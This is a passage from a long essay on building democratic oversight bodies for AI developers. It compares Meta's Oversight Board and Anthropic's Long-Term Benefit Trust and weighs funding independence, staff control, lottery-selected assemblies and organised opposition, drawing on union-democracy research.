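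That is a good record for an advisory body, and the board has often criticised its founder. When it reviewed Facebook's ban on Donald Trump in 2021, it said that the company's rules gave no basis for an indefinite suspension, and disclosed that Facebook had declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions. But in a percentage, a clearer notice to users counts as much as a change that costs Meta money. The percentage also leaves out decisions on which Meta never asked for advice. In January 2025 the company made some of the most important changes to its content rules in years, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxing its rules on hateful speech, without first consulting the board. Three months later, the board complained that Meta had acted hastily.

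The board has dealt with AI mainly by ruling on posts that people made with it. In a 2024 case about an altered video of Joe Biden, it criticised Meta's rule against manipulated videos for covering only some of those made with AI, and recommended labels instead. Meta began labelling AI-made content that spring. In June 2025 the board ruled on a fake video in which the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo seemed to promote an online game. Neither case concerned how Meta's own models answer users.

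Meta pays for the board through the trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that in 2024 the company promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026, co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the board's operations through 2028. MediaPost puts the new money at $13 million, less than half of one year's funding under the earlier promise.

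The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid in, but it can stop adding to it. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta has told board members that it may stop funding the board after 2028. It cut the funding significantly in 2026 and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Platformer's sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. One possible outcome was a break with Meta, after which the trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

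Nobody has shown that Meta made these cuts to punish the board, and Platformer reports that they came amid cost-cutting and a shift to automated moderation. But whatever Meta's motive, a board member who knows that colleagues may lose their jobs next year has a reason to be tactful toward the company.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects company directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect some of the directors, with the number set to increase over time. They can now elect four of the seven.

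Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Anthropic announced that the economist Ben Bernanke was joining them, it said that trustees own no shares and are paid only for their time and service. The trust is meant to take the public's interests into account, but Anthropic does not claim that it represents the public. The trust has no constituency, so most of Strauss's tests cannot apply to it.

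*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the sitting trustees choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. The advance notice gives the company a chance to object in private, but no veto. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and one of the five places was vacant at the time. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, notes that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rule that committee members be independent.

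The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If they disliked a passage in Claude's constitution, they could advise the company to change it or, in the end, replace directors, but they could not rewrite it themselves. Earlier the same month, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give its directors time to object.

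loops also described how the trust could lose its majority without anybody overruling it. One of its four directors had resigned in May, and it had not yet named a replacement. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom shareholders had elected, and under the charter at the time the chief executive could break a tie. A body that relies on a majority of one should have a deadline for filling vacancies.

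The new share structure gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the flotation, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, on terms the company had not published. The founders, employees and other stockholders are not accountable to the public.

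Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. A patient harmed by a model might sue over the harm, but could not sue the directors for giving patients' interests too little weight.

| | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
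|---|---|---|
| Who selects new members | Sitting members | Sitting trustees |
| Strongest power | Binding rulings on individual posts | Electing four of seven directors |
| Power over general rules | Advice, with a reply within 60 days | Advice, and the choice of directors |
| How it could lose its influence | Meta stops paying or stops asking | Founders and employees overrule it, or it leaves a seat empty |
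| Whom the public can vote out | Nobody | Nobody |

Both bodies are protected against some kinds of company pressure, and their members may do excellent work. But a group that chooses its own successors can become less representative of the public for years before outsiders can do much about it. A developer that wants a representative body needs to found it differently.

The developer could pay an outside organisation, such as a university or a public ombudsman, to appoint a temporary committee. The committee would draft a charter, publish it for comment and run the first selection of members within a year. It would then dissolve, and nobody who had served on it could sit on the first council. The developer would have to agree to whatever the charter required of it, such as a duty to reply, but it would have no veto over how the council chose its members or its chair. The constituency should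 worry if the committee extends its own term. A short delay may be justified, but a committee still preparing for elections in its third year has in effect taken the council's place.

### Keeping the developer's money at a distance

Once a council exists, its independence depends heavily on its budget and staff. Each of the usual protections has a weakness, and some of these weaknesses are visible in the council's own records.

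| Protection | What can still go wrong | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders | They may have the same interests | One of them pays more than half, or a subject leaves the agenda when a grant ends |
| Money committed for years ahead | The commitment eventually runs out | Critical reports become rarer or later as renewal approaches |
| Staff whom the members hire | The chair's allies may control the hiring | Staff turn down most research requests from the chair's opponents |
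| A separate channel to the constituency | Someone may delay or filter messages | Criticism of the chair takes weeks to arrive, while her own messages go out the same day |

Suppose a council costs $6 million a year. If the developer renews the grant every January, a member drafting a critical report in November will be worrying about whether it will jeopardize the renewal. With three funders paying $2 million each, the council could lose any one of them and survive, though with cuts. But the funders need to be independent of one another. Three foundations invested in the same AI company would all lose money if the council persuaded that company to give up a profitable product. The council can also become dependent on a developer for free access to models, computing power and an office, which the developer can withdraw much faster than a grant.

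A rolling commitment works better than an annual grant. The developer first puts $18 million, enough to cover three years' costs, into an irrevocable trust, then adds $6 million each year. If it stops paying after a report it dislikes, the council still has three years to finish its work and look for other money. The missed payment would also be public. By contrast, the Oversight Board's funding may stop after a set date.

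An endowment removes even that threat. If the council could safely spend about 4% of its capital each year, it would need $150 million. That is a large sum for a foundation, but it is roughly 0.13% of the $117 billion or so that Zinner reports Anthropic expected to keep from its flotation and a simultaneous private share sale. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a developer of that size not to fund a council, though smaller developers would probably have to share one.

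Permanent funding would free a council from depending on the developer, but also from depending on its constituents. The March of Dimes found a new cause after the polio vaccine arrived, and an endowed council could likewise keep meeting long after people had stopped caring about its work. As a safeguard, the constituency could vote every six years on whether the council should continue. If it voted no, the remaining money would go to a purpose named in the charter, but none of it should go to the developer or an organisation that council members run.

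Governments could also collect a levy from developers and pass it on to the body. No developer could then withhold its share, but the government might use its control of the money to influence the body, especially on questions such as how a model should discuss government ministers.

### Staff who work for all the members

A council with independent funding can still be controlled by one person. Strauss reports that the constitutions of American unions let national presidents appoint much of the paid staff. The presidents' powers are in some cases almost dictatorial. In some unions, officers must give the president undated letters of absence, which he could presumably date whenever he liked. Most members of American unions' executive boards also work full-time for the union, which may make them less willing to oppose the president.

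Staff can steer an AI council's decisions because its members are part-time. If members meet for two days a month, the staff will spend the rest of the month choosing witnesses, summarising evidence and drafting the options members vote on. Facilitators can also influence the discussions they run. A director who answers only to the chair, or who hopes to work for the developer afterwards, can affect the outcome without telling anyone how to vote.

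The members should hire the director themselves. On a council of 24, five members drawn by lot could interview the candidates and propose one for the full council to confirm by a two-thirds vote. If the director had a fixed four-year term and could be dismissed only by a two-thirds vote, she could go against the chair's wishes without losing her job. The charter could also bar her from working for the developer for two years after she leaves.

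A determined majority could still hire an ally as director, so any six members should be able to commission research from a reserved part of the budget without the director's approval. Strauss describes a similar arrangement in unions, where separately elected officers with their own budgets and staff can check the president. He adds that spreading power this way can make a union less efficient. Six members could waste the money on research that supports what they already think, but this would probably do less harm than letting the director control all the evidence.

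Junior staff also need protection. Strauss suggests that when union employees have a union of their own, they can speak more freely because their bosses can't dismiss them arbitrarily. But they may also become less responsive to the members. A council could reduce that problem by having members review the staff's work each year, while leaving individual dismissals to an outside panel.

Paid roles for members need similar rules. In the earlier example, the director gave nearly all of them to members who had supported her plan. If she had drawn the names by lot, members could have opposed her at the next vote without hurting their chances of getting a paid role.

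Some technical staff will probably have to come from the developer, since few other people know how its models work. The council can limit their influence by asking a second expert, with no ties to the company, to comment on any advice that would rule out an option. If an engineer on loan says that a rule about medical advice is impossible to train, members should hear from someone who has tried to train a similar rule elsewhere. It would be a warning sign if the council had accepted every such claim for two years without asking for a second opinion.

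### A channel that the leaders don't control

Control of the union newspaper has helped many union presidents stay in office. Some unions' rules give every candidate equal access to the paper, and American law also requires unions to send out a candidate's campaign literature at the candidate's expense. These rules help at election time, but a council also needs a channel between elections, because most of the decisions that constituents might want to challenge happen then.

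An outside election company could hold the list of constituents and send messages on request, so that neither the council's staff nor its critics saw anyone's address. Candidates, or any group of six members, could send a message of up to 500 words to the whole constituency. The company could reject spam, threats and private information but could not otherwise edit what people wrote.

Ordinary constituents need access too, but 60,000 people will stop reading if anyone can email them every day. Any 50 constituents might be allowed to send a proposal to a random sample of 3,000. If at least 60 of those people signed it, the company would send it to everyone. If the whole constituency signed at the same rate, the proposal would collect about 1,200 signatures, twice the 600 needed to put an item on the council's agenda. Most bad ideas would not get past the sample, and the chair would have no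 say in which proposals went to everyone.

The channel is harder to protect when the constituency is a model's users, because the developer has their contact details and may refuse to share them for privacy reasons. It could instead promise to show the council's messages in its app, unaltered and within two days. Members could test this by opening accounts in several countries and recording when each message arrived. They should test criticism of the developer as well as routine announcements, since the developer might delay only the criticism.

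## Choosing members by lottery

Elections favour people who are confident, well known or practised at campaigning, and anyone who appoints members can appoint friends. Selection by lottery, also called sortition, avoids both problems. Organisers choose members at random, usually so that the group matches the public in age, sex, region and similar traits. Citizens' assemblies work this way, and many people who want the public to have a say over AI prefer them to any elected body.

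### How organisers draw an assembly

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the two stages of the draw. Organisers first invite a large random sample of the public, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. A computer then picks the members from the pool at random, but only in combinations that meet quotas. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) gives the example of a panel of 100 with exactly 50 women and 20 to 23 people with a college degree.

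Most people turn the invitation down. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) uses a database of assemblies and similar panels kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the 343 cases with usable figures, the median acceptance rate was 4%, and nine out of ten were below 11%. Organisers count acceptance differently. Of the 5,000 people contacted for a 2017 British assembly on Brexit, 2,742 (55%) were interested in principle and 1,155 (23%) agreed to enter the pool, and either figure could be given as the acceptance rate.

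Suppose a council needs 40 members and writes to 10,000 people, 3,000 of whom have degrees. If 240 graduates and 160 non-graduates volunteer, the acceptance rate is the usual 4%, but graduates make up 60% of the volunteers and 30% of the public. A simple draw from the volunteers would give graduates about 24 of the 40 seats. A quota matching their share of the public cuts that to 12, so each graduate volunteer has a 5% chance of a seat and each non-graduate volunteer a 17.5% chance.

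The graduates' lower odds make up for the uneven response to the letters. Of the people sent letters, 12 of 3,000 graduates and 28 of 7,000 non-graduates get a seat, which is 0.4% of each group. But the unequal odds give people a reason to lie, since a graduate who ticked "no degree" would more than triple her chances. Better software can reduce this advantage, but Spada and Peixoto note that it can't eliminate it.

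Software can also limit the organisers' discretion. *Maximally Random Sortition* proposes a method in which the quotas alone determine how likely every possible panel is, so nobody can quietly favour one panel over another. The organisers still choose the quotas, though. If they set quotas for age and sex but not for education or chatbot use, a panel on AI may still consist mostly of graduates who are enthusiastic about AI.

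### How often small groups miss out

If a group makes up 1% of the public, a simple random draw for 150 seats has about a 22% chance (0.99^150) of choosing nobody from it. Most panels are much smaller, and the median size in the OECD database is 40.

| Seats | Chance that a 1% group gets no seat | Chance that a 10% group gets no seat |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 79% | 8% |
| 40 | 67% | 1.5% |
| 150 | 22% | Almost nil |
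| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | Almost nil |

Organisers can reserve a seat for a small group that the decision particularly affects, such as blind people on a panel about how a model describes images. They can't do this for every small group, let alone for every combination of traits. Spada and Peixoto calculate that a panel with just one person from every combination of five age groups, five income bands, five levels of education, five regions and two sexes would need 1,250 members (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2).

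Chance also affects votes. If 60% of the public supports a policy, the share of supporters in a random group of 40 will usually fall between 45% and 75%. The chance that supporters won't have a majority when the group first meets is about 13%, compared with less than 1% in a group of 150.

Several handbooks for organisers recommend passing a proposal only if about 80% of members support it. Most of the public would then probably agree with the proposals that pass, even if the panel was somewhat unrepresentative. But a high threshold favours whatever rule is already in place. If 75% of a panel wanted a model to stop flirting with users, the proposal would fail and the developer's existing rule would stand.

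### What balancing can't fix

Quotas correct only for traits that organisers measure. They can't correct for willingness to take part, because everyone in the pool has already agreed to.

In the example above, 160 of the 7,000 non-graduates volunteered. Suppose half of the 7,000 deeply distrust AI companies, and most of that half regard the council as a publicity stunt. If only 35 of the 160 volunteers come from the distrustful half, it will get about six of the 28 non-graduate seats instead of its fair share of 14. The published figures for age, sex, region and education could still match the census.

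Nobody knows how often this happens, but the reasons people give for refusing suggest that it does. Spada and Peixoto cite a study by Vincent Jacquet, who found that some people refused because they were busy or disliked public meetings, while others felt alienated from politics or expected the panel to change nothing. Expecting a developer to ignore the panel probably has a lot to do with a person's opinion of AI, though being busy may have little to do with it.

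Higher pay and childcare would bring in some of those who are busy. Making attendance compulsory would not solve everything, since American juries still lean towards white, older and more educated people even though attendance is mandatory. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a statistical remedy, which estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation and gives a better chance of selection to the kinds of people who rarely do. The method relies on public survey data, so it can correct for traits that such surveys cover but not for a private suspicion that the exercise is pointless.

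A council can at least ask everyone it invites, including people who decline, one or two questions about the subject and publish the answers beside those of its members. If 40% of the people who replied distrust the developer but only 15% of members do, readers should know that before they see the recommendations. Readers have reason to distrust an organiser who calls a panel "representative" but won't say how many people declined the invitation.

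Spada and Peixoto conclude that organisers should stop defending small panels as miniature versions of the public. They suggest defending them partly as a way to keep organised minorities from dominating a decision. For a body that has to resist oligarchy, this protection would be more valuable than a close resemblance to the public.

### Whether lotteries prevent oligarchy

Some causes of oligarchy disappear when members can't seek re-election. They don't need a campaign organisation, and nobody can win their loyalty by promising to renominate them. A bus driver who serves for six months and then returns to her route has little time to grow apart from other bus drivers. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that lotteries let the "responsibility and privilege" of decision-making rotate.

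But lotteries make the members' lack of expertise a bigger problem. The early English unions that chose delegates by lot gave up the custom as the work grew harder, and a panel on AI faces hard work from the start. Its members don't know one another, have no experience of the subject or of running an assembly, and depend on people who have plenty of both. The organisers choose the question, the facilitators run the discussion, the experts explain what is possible, and the permanent staff stay on after the members leave.

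Facilitators can shape the result without meaning to. Suppose a member says she doesn't believe the company's figures on how often its model gives dangerous medical advice. The facilitator, who has to fit 40 people's remarks on one board, writes "need for better data". An hour later the panel votes on a recommendation to collect better data, which doesn't mention her doubts about the company's figures.

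Members chosen by lottery resemble the public, but the public can't punish them for bad decisions. An elected member who ignored her constituents might at least worry about the next election. Elstub and Khoban's *Citizens' assemblies* lists among the main criticisms of such bodies that participants have little control over their agendas and that public authorities easily co-opt them.

It would help if the members chose at least half of the expert witnesses and a fresh lottery decided who drafts each set of recommendations. It would also help to limit each facilitation firm to two assemblies in a row, so that none comes to depend on the developer for repeat business. If the same firm, director and three professors had appeared at every assembly for five years, that would be a warning sign, however often the members changed.

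### The French climate convention

The body that commissions an assembly can keep much of the power over it, as France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows. President Emmanuel Macron set up the convention in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Organisers called randomly generated phone numbers and chose 150 people, balanced by sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of area. The government asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. A government-appointed committee planned the sessions, and lawyers helped the members turn their ideas into legal text.

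The members produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron had promised to send them "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. He immediately rejected three, including a 4% tax on large dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. Others became law in a weaker form. The members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. Macron dropped a planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution after the two houses of parliament failed to agree on the wording.

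Counts of how many proposals the government carried out vary widely because people disagree about whether to include diluted versions. In February 2021, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. By then they had founded an association to defend their work, but 150 people with no larger membership to support them could do little when the government and parliament weakened the proposals.

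The climate convention did influence a major law, which is more than most panels achieve. France also held a convention on the end of life, and in 2023 about three-quarters of its members supported some form of assisted dying. The National Assembly passed a bill to allow it in May 2025. The climate convention's main weakness was that nobody could enforce Macron's promise. A developer could just as easily break the same promise to a panel on AI, unless it had also accepted a duty to reply by a deadline.

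### The permanent council in Ostbelgien

Ostbelgien, a German-speaking region of Belgium with about 80,000 people, has tried to solve this problem by making the lottery permanent. In 2019 its parliament set up a Citizens' Council that decides when to hold an assembly, chooses the subject and checks what politicians do with the results. Each assembly has 25 to 50 members drawn by lot. The council's 24 members have already served in an assembly, according to *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024).

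Politicians must discuss each assembly's recommendations at three public meetings. At the first, the citizens present their recommendations. Four to six weeks later, the politicians say which they might carry out, and a year after that they report on what they have done. In between, the council can question ministers and committees.

*The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) counts six assemblies in the first five years. The council replaces a third of its members after each assembly, so a full term covers about three assemblies. Parliament had planned one to three assemblies a year, but the council and its staff couldn't follow up on so many at once. The law now provides for five in each five-year parliament. If the council keeps replacing a third of its members after each assembly, holding assemblies less often will lengthen members' terms to roughly three years.

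Power has gathered in a few places, though nobody has taken over the council. The public suggested 23 subjects for the first assembly, and the council's 24 members decided which of them the public could then support. They ruled out ten as too local, too personal or outside the region's powers, including all three on political reform. They may well have been right about the region's powers. Of the 13 subjects put to the public, only two, care and inclusive education, collected the required 100 signatures.

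Between the second and third of the first assembly's four meetings, a few members wrote a draft that set the four priority areas. According to Gebauer and colleagues, the assembly made few substantial changes after that. The drafters had been strangers with no special standing a few months earlier, which suggests that a lottery doesn't stop a few people from taking the lead once somebody has to write a draft.

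Parliament has also gained influence. The signature rule was dropped because few subjects met it, and at least one subject must now come from the committee of party groups that sets parliament's agenda. Velghe and colleagues think this could give citizens a say before politicians make up their minds, but advise watching how much of the citizens' agenda parliament sets.

The reported results are promising but vague. Early on, politicians often replied that a recommendation was too imprecise or that the policy already existed, so the citizens began to explain their reasons in more detail. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports easier access to low-income housing, seats for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living facilities, and new money to attract young people into nursing. However, *45 ideas on the future of housing*, by Mehr Demokratie,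 a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy, notes that there is no official count of how many recommendations politicians have carried out.

The most useful practice for an AI council to copy is the regional council's follow-up after each assembly. Its members have gone beyond what the law requires by arranging informal meetings with ministers and sitting in on parliamentary committees. Members who remember what last year's assembly meant can object when a minister misreads it. The Convention in France had no such body with legal standing. A developer may be harder to follow up with than a regional government, though, because nobody elected it and it can refuse to meet.

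### Lottery-based forums on AI

Meta has organised the largest forums. Its Community Forums use a method called Deliberative Polling, which James Fishkin's team at Stanford University developed. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. They don't write recommendations together, so the result is a record of their opinions before and after discussion.

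*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on Meta's October 2023 forum, which covered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a comparison group that only filled in surveys. 1,545 people took part online over a weekend, and 1,108 completed the comparison surveys.

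The report calls the participants highly representative, but YouGov recruits from people who have signed up to answer surveys, so this was not a lottery of the whole public. Weighting corrected the results for age, sex and education, but it could not change who had spoken in the small groups. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because 74% of the comparison group completed the final survey but only 39% of those invited to the forum attended. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may change their minds differently from people willing only to fill in a survey.

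Participants became more favourable to AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. Because this result suits a company that makes chatbots, the briefing material deserves a close look, although an outside committee had vetted it. But the forum did more than promote AI, since the share who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States.

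Meta held another forum in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants wanted AI agents to remember earlier conversations, adapt to local culture and respond to emotional cues, especially if users could see and control what the agents were doing.

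In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum of 503 people in India and the United States. Participants liked AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions, but were more open to this if the agent had to ask for approval before finishing. Several independent organisations checked the briefing material, which is better than a company checking its own. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announces another round with more companies in 2026.

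Public bodies and universities have run smaller assemblies that resemble the usual model more closely.

| Assembly | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, described in 2024 | 40 residents from 21 states, eight days by video | Most wanted government agencies and courts to decide who is at fault when AI causes harm |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 residents, alongside a survey of 734 | 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and human control |
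| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | 40 residents, three weekends | 35 recommendations, including regular checks for errors and bias, pilot projects and staff training |

Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, describes the American assembly, which she helped to run. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the Swiss one. In Snohomish County, the members put in more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 hours each. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that they also asked for residents to stay involved in fundamental decisions about AI.

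Participants in the forums mostly agreed that people want to know when they are dealing with AI and to keep control over it. This may be what the public wants, or it may be what almost any group would support after a weekend of polite discussion. The forums differed more in what organisers let participants discuss. Meta's participants discussed how a chatbot should behave, while Zhang's also discussed who should judge the companies, and most did not want the developers to do it.

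It is also hard to see what the companies did with the results. Meta's overview of the forums gives one example. After a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, the company added an automatic speech detection tool to help with muting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists findings but no resulting product changes. DemocracyNext's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, raises a more basic doubt in the group's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She asks whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is supposed to govern can amount to democratic oversight.

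### A fast global consultation

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks the companies should run something much larger, because nobody else can reach enough people in time. In her 2026 *Noema* essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes a global consultation in three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before.

AI models would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and summarise the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. People from around the world would then discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, ideally with referendums, and a global citizens' assembly could approve, change or replace the text. Landemore doesn't expect the document to be legally enforceable. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human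 Rights, which governments often violate but face some consequences for ignoring.

The first tier is clearly feasible. Landemore points out that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But the tier's participants would be users who chose to answer, not people picked by lottery. It would also give great power to whoever writes the instructions for the model that summarises the replies. Landemore acknowledges this danger and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Her remedy is to have several models debate the draft and to let people correct it in the later tiers.

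*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) argues that language models can help people find information and form groups, but should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, which need fair and transparent procedures because people have conflicting interests. A summary that most people find acceptable could hide such a conflict. If half the world wants a model to obey local blasphemy laws and half doesn't, "respect cultural differences" might win wide support without settling whether the model should obey those laws.

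Landemore compares the plan's unrepresentative start to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. The comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because women won the vote largely by organising for decades, and the plan doesn't explain who would organise for the people left out of the first draft. Someone would also have to pay for the slower tiers after the companies already have a document they can call democratic.

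### Farrell and Han's objection

Farrell, the critic of OpenAI's grants, and the political scientist Hahrie Han think this problem affects lotteries in general. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that temporary panels rely on people setting their interests aside and reasoning together, without the unions, parties and other groups that help people understand those interests. Members of a lasting group learn to bargain with one another, and those who lose a decision accept it because they may win a later one, which members of a panel that meets for only three weekends can't expect.

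Their main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, child-care centres and Black barbershops. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while many of its Muslim, rural and barbershop members approved. The disagreement could easily have split the coalition, but its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday, and its leaders for three hours a month, to practise settling such differences. It stayed together and in 2023 helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

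A random panel could have discussed abortion just as politely, but it could not have delivered votes in the senate afterwards. This is the most persuasive part of the argument for anyone designing an AI council, because a developer has little to fear from ignoring a panel whose 40 members have gone back to their jobs.

The evidence is weaker than the argument, though. The account of ISAIAH comes largely from its former executive director, and Farrell and Han admit that most such groups don't work nearly as well. They also mention that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. As evidence that lotteries fail, they say Macron's assemblies appear to have failed, but the work they cite is from 2022, before the second French convention finished.

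Defenders of lotteries can answer that lasting groups may themselves become oligarchies, and that a lottery gives people who belong to no group a chance of a seat. Landemore's essay is not a direct reply to the objection, however. Spada and Peixoto's argument about organised minorities also applies, since any lobby would find it hard to fill a random panel with its own supporters.

Independence from organised interests may be useful in itself. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a group of hunters who will catch a stag only if each trusts the others to stay at their posts. Rival companies and governments would each slow down if they believed the rest would too, so they need a witness they can all believe. An American union or a Chinese business association could not be that witness, but a randomly chosen global assembly might be, if people in both countries trusted the draw.

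The philosopher Cristina Lafont sees a role for such panels but opposes giving them the power to decide. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017), she argues that this would make the political system less legitimate. Panel members change their minds as they learn, but the rest of the public has not been through the same process and would have to obey people whose reasons it never heard. This is a strong argument against letting a panel of 40 people settle how a model discusses abortion, unless others can challenge the result.

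The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Farrell and Han accept that citizens' juries can play a supporting role, and say that longer-lasting assemblies would probably do better because their members would develop shared interests. Ostbelgien's council may be an example, since its members serve long enough to get to know one another and the ministers, but not long enough to make a career of it.

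### What would settle the dispute

If Farrell and Han are right, developers will drop a panel's costly recommendations soon after it disbands unless an organised group takes them up. The defenders' view implies instead that publicity and good arguments will keep developers following most of the recommendations, and that organised groups will often want something different from what informed members of the public want.

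A developer could test the first prediction by asking a panel for 40 recommendations of similar importance. A lottery would assign 20 to a coalition of user and patient groups, which would have a small budget to press for them. The other 20 would only be entered in a public log. After two years, outside reviewers would check which recommendations the model still followed. With so few cases, only a large gap would be convincing, such as 15 still in force against 7. The reviewers should also look separately at recommendations that cost the developer money, because a company may keep the cheap ones without any pressure.

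To test the second, researchers could give the same briefing to a large random sample of the public and compare its answers with the positions of both the panel and the organised groups. If the groups matched the sample as closely as the panel did, the charge that they speak only for themselves would be much weaker.

Ostbelgien could provide some evidence sooner, because its politicians already have to report in public on each assembly's recommendations. Researchers could use those reports to count what became law and check whether the proposals that council members followed up most closely did better than the rest. The climate convention fits Farrell and Han's prediction fairly well, since its costliest proposals fared badly, but one case can't show whether a larger organisation would have saved them.

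## Protecting organised opposition

Organised groups can press a developer to carry out a council's recommendations. They can also challenge the council's own leaders, which a dissatisfied member can rarely do alone. Strauss points out that a candidate for national union office with no group behind her may be unknown outside her own local. If the president has served long enough, members may even see a challenge to him as treason to the union.

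Herman Benson, a campaigner for union democracy, recalls that just before Congress legislated on the subject in 1959, William Leiserson judged that most American unions had one-party government, with only one organised group at the top. The famous exception was the International Typographical Union, the printers' union that Lipset cited against the iron law.

### Two parties in the printers' union

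Two lasting parties competed for the printers' top offices, and each accepted that the other might win. Lipset first wrote about them in a 1943 student paper at Columbia University. In the early 1950s he began a full study with Martin Trow, and James Coleman joined them after the survey data had been collected. They published the results in 1956 in the book *Union Democracy*, which has the same title as Strauss's paper.

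The three drew on the union's history and election records, and on interviews in its New York local with ordinary members, the chairmen of printing shops, and the leaders of both parties. For the basic sample of only 434 men, the researchers chose shops first and then printers within them, so they could compare men of similar background who worked in different places, such as a large shop and a small one. If such men behaved differently, their surroundings were a more likely cause than their personalities. Lipset reports that the differences were large and consistent.

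In *Union Democracy Reexamined*, Levi, Olson and colleagues (2008) summarise the book's explanation of the union's democracy. The union's locals largely governed themselves, so the national officers did not control every post from which a rival might start. Support for the national opposition was strongest in large locals, because small ones depended too heavily on the national leadership to defy it.

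Printers also formed an unusually strong occupational community. They were skilled and well educated, and they talked at work. Many worked nights and so spent their free time with other printers. A printer could therefore hear about an officer's mistakes from a friend, without relying on a newspaper the officer controlled.

Officers of the printers' union had little to lose in an election, because the union paid them hardly more than printers earned and they could return to a secure trade if defeated. Lipset later made a similar point about airline pilots, who could treat union office as a temporary service. Officers from unskilled jobs have much more to lose, and Strauss expects them to fight for their posts by "all means, fair or foul".

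Finally, printers regarded opposition as legitimate. They saw campaigning against the president as normal, and the president's supporters expected to do the same if they lost. The book attributed this to a commitment to democratic values, but Strauss notes that nobody really knows how such a commitment develops.

### The printers' decline

Kay Stratton returned to the union about thirty years later and published her findings in 1989. By then it had drifted towards oligarchy, and Levi and colleagues report that Stratton saw this as a sign that Michels's tendencies eventually prevail, even in very democratic unions. According to Strauss, she attributed the drift partly to the merger of many of the union's small locals.

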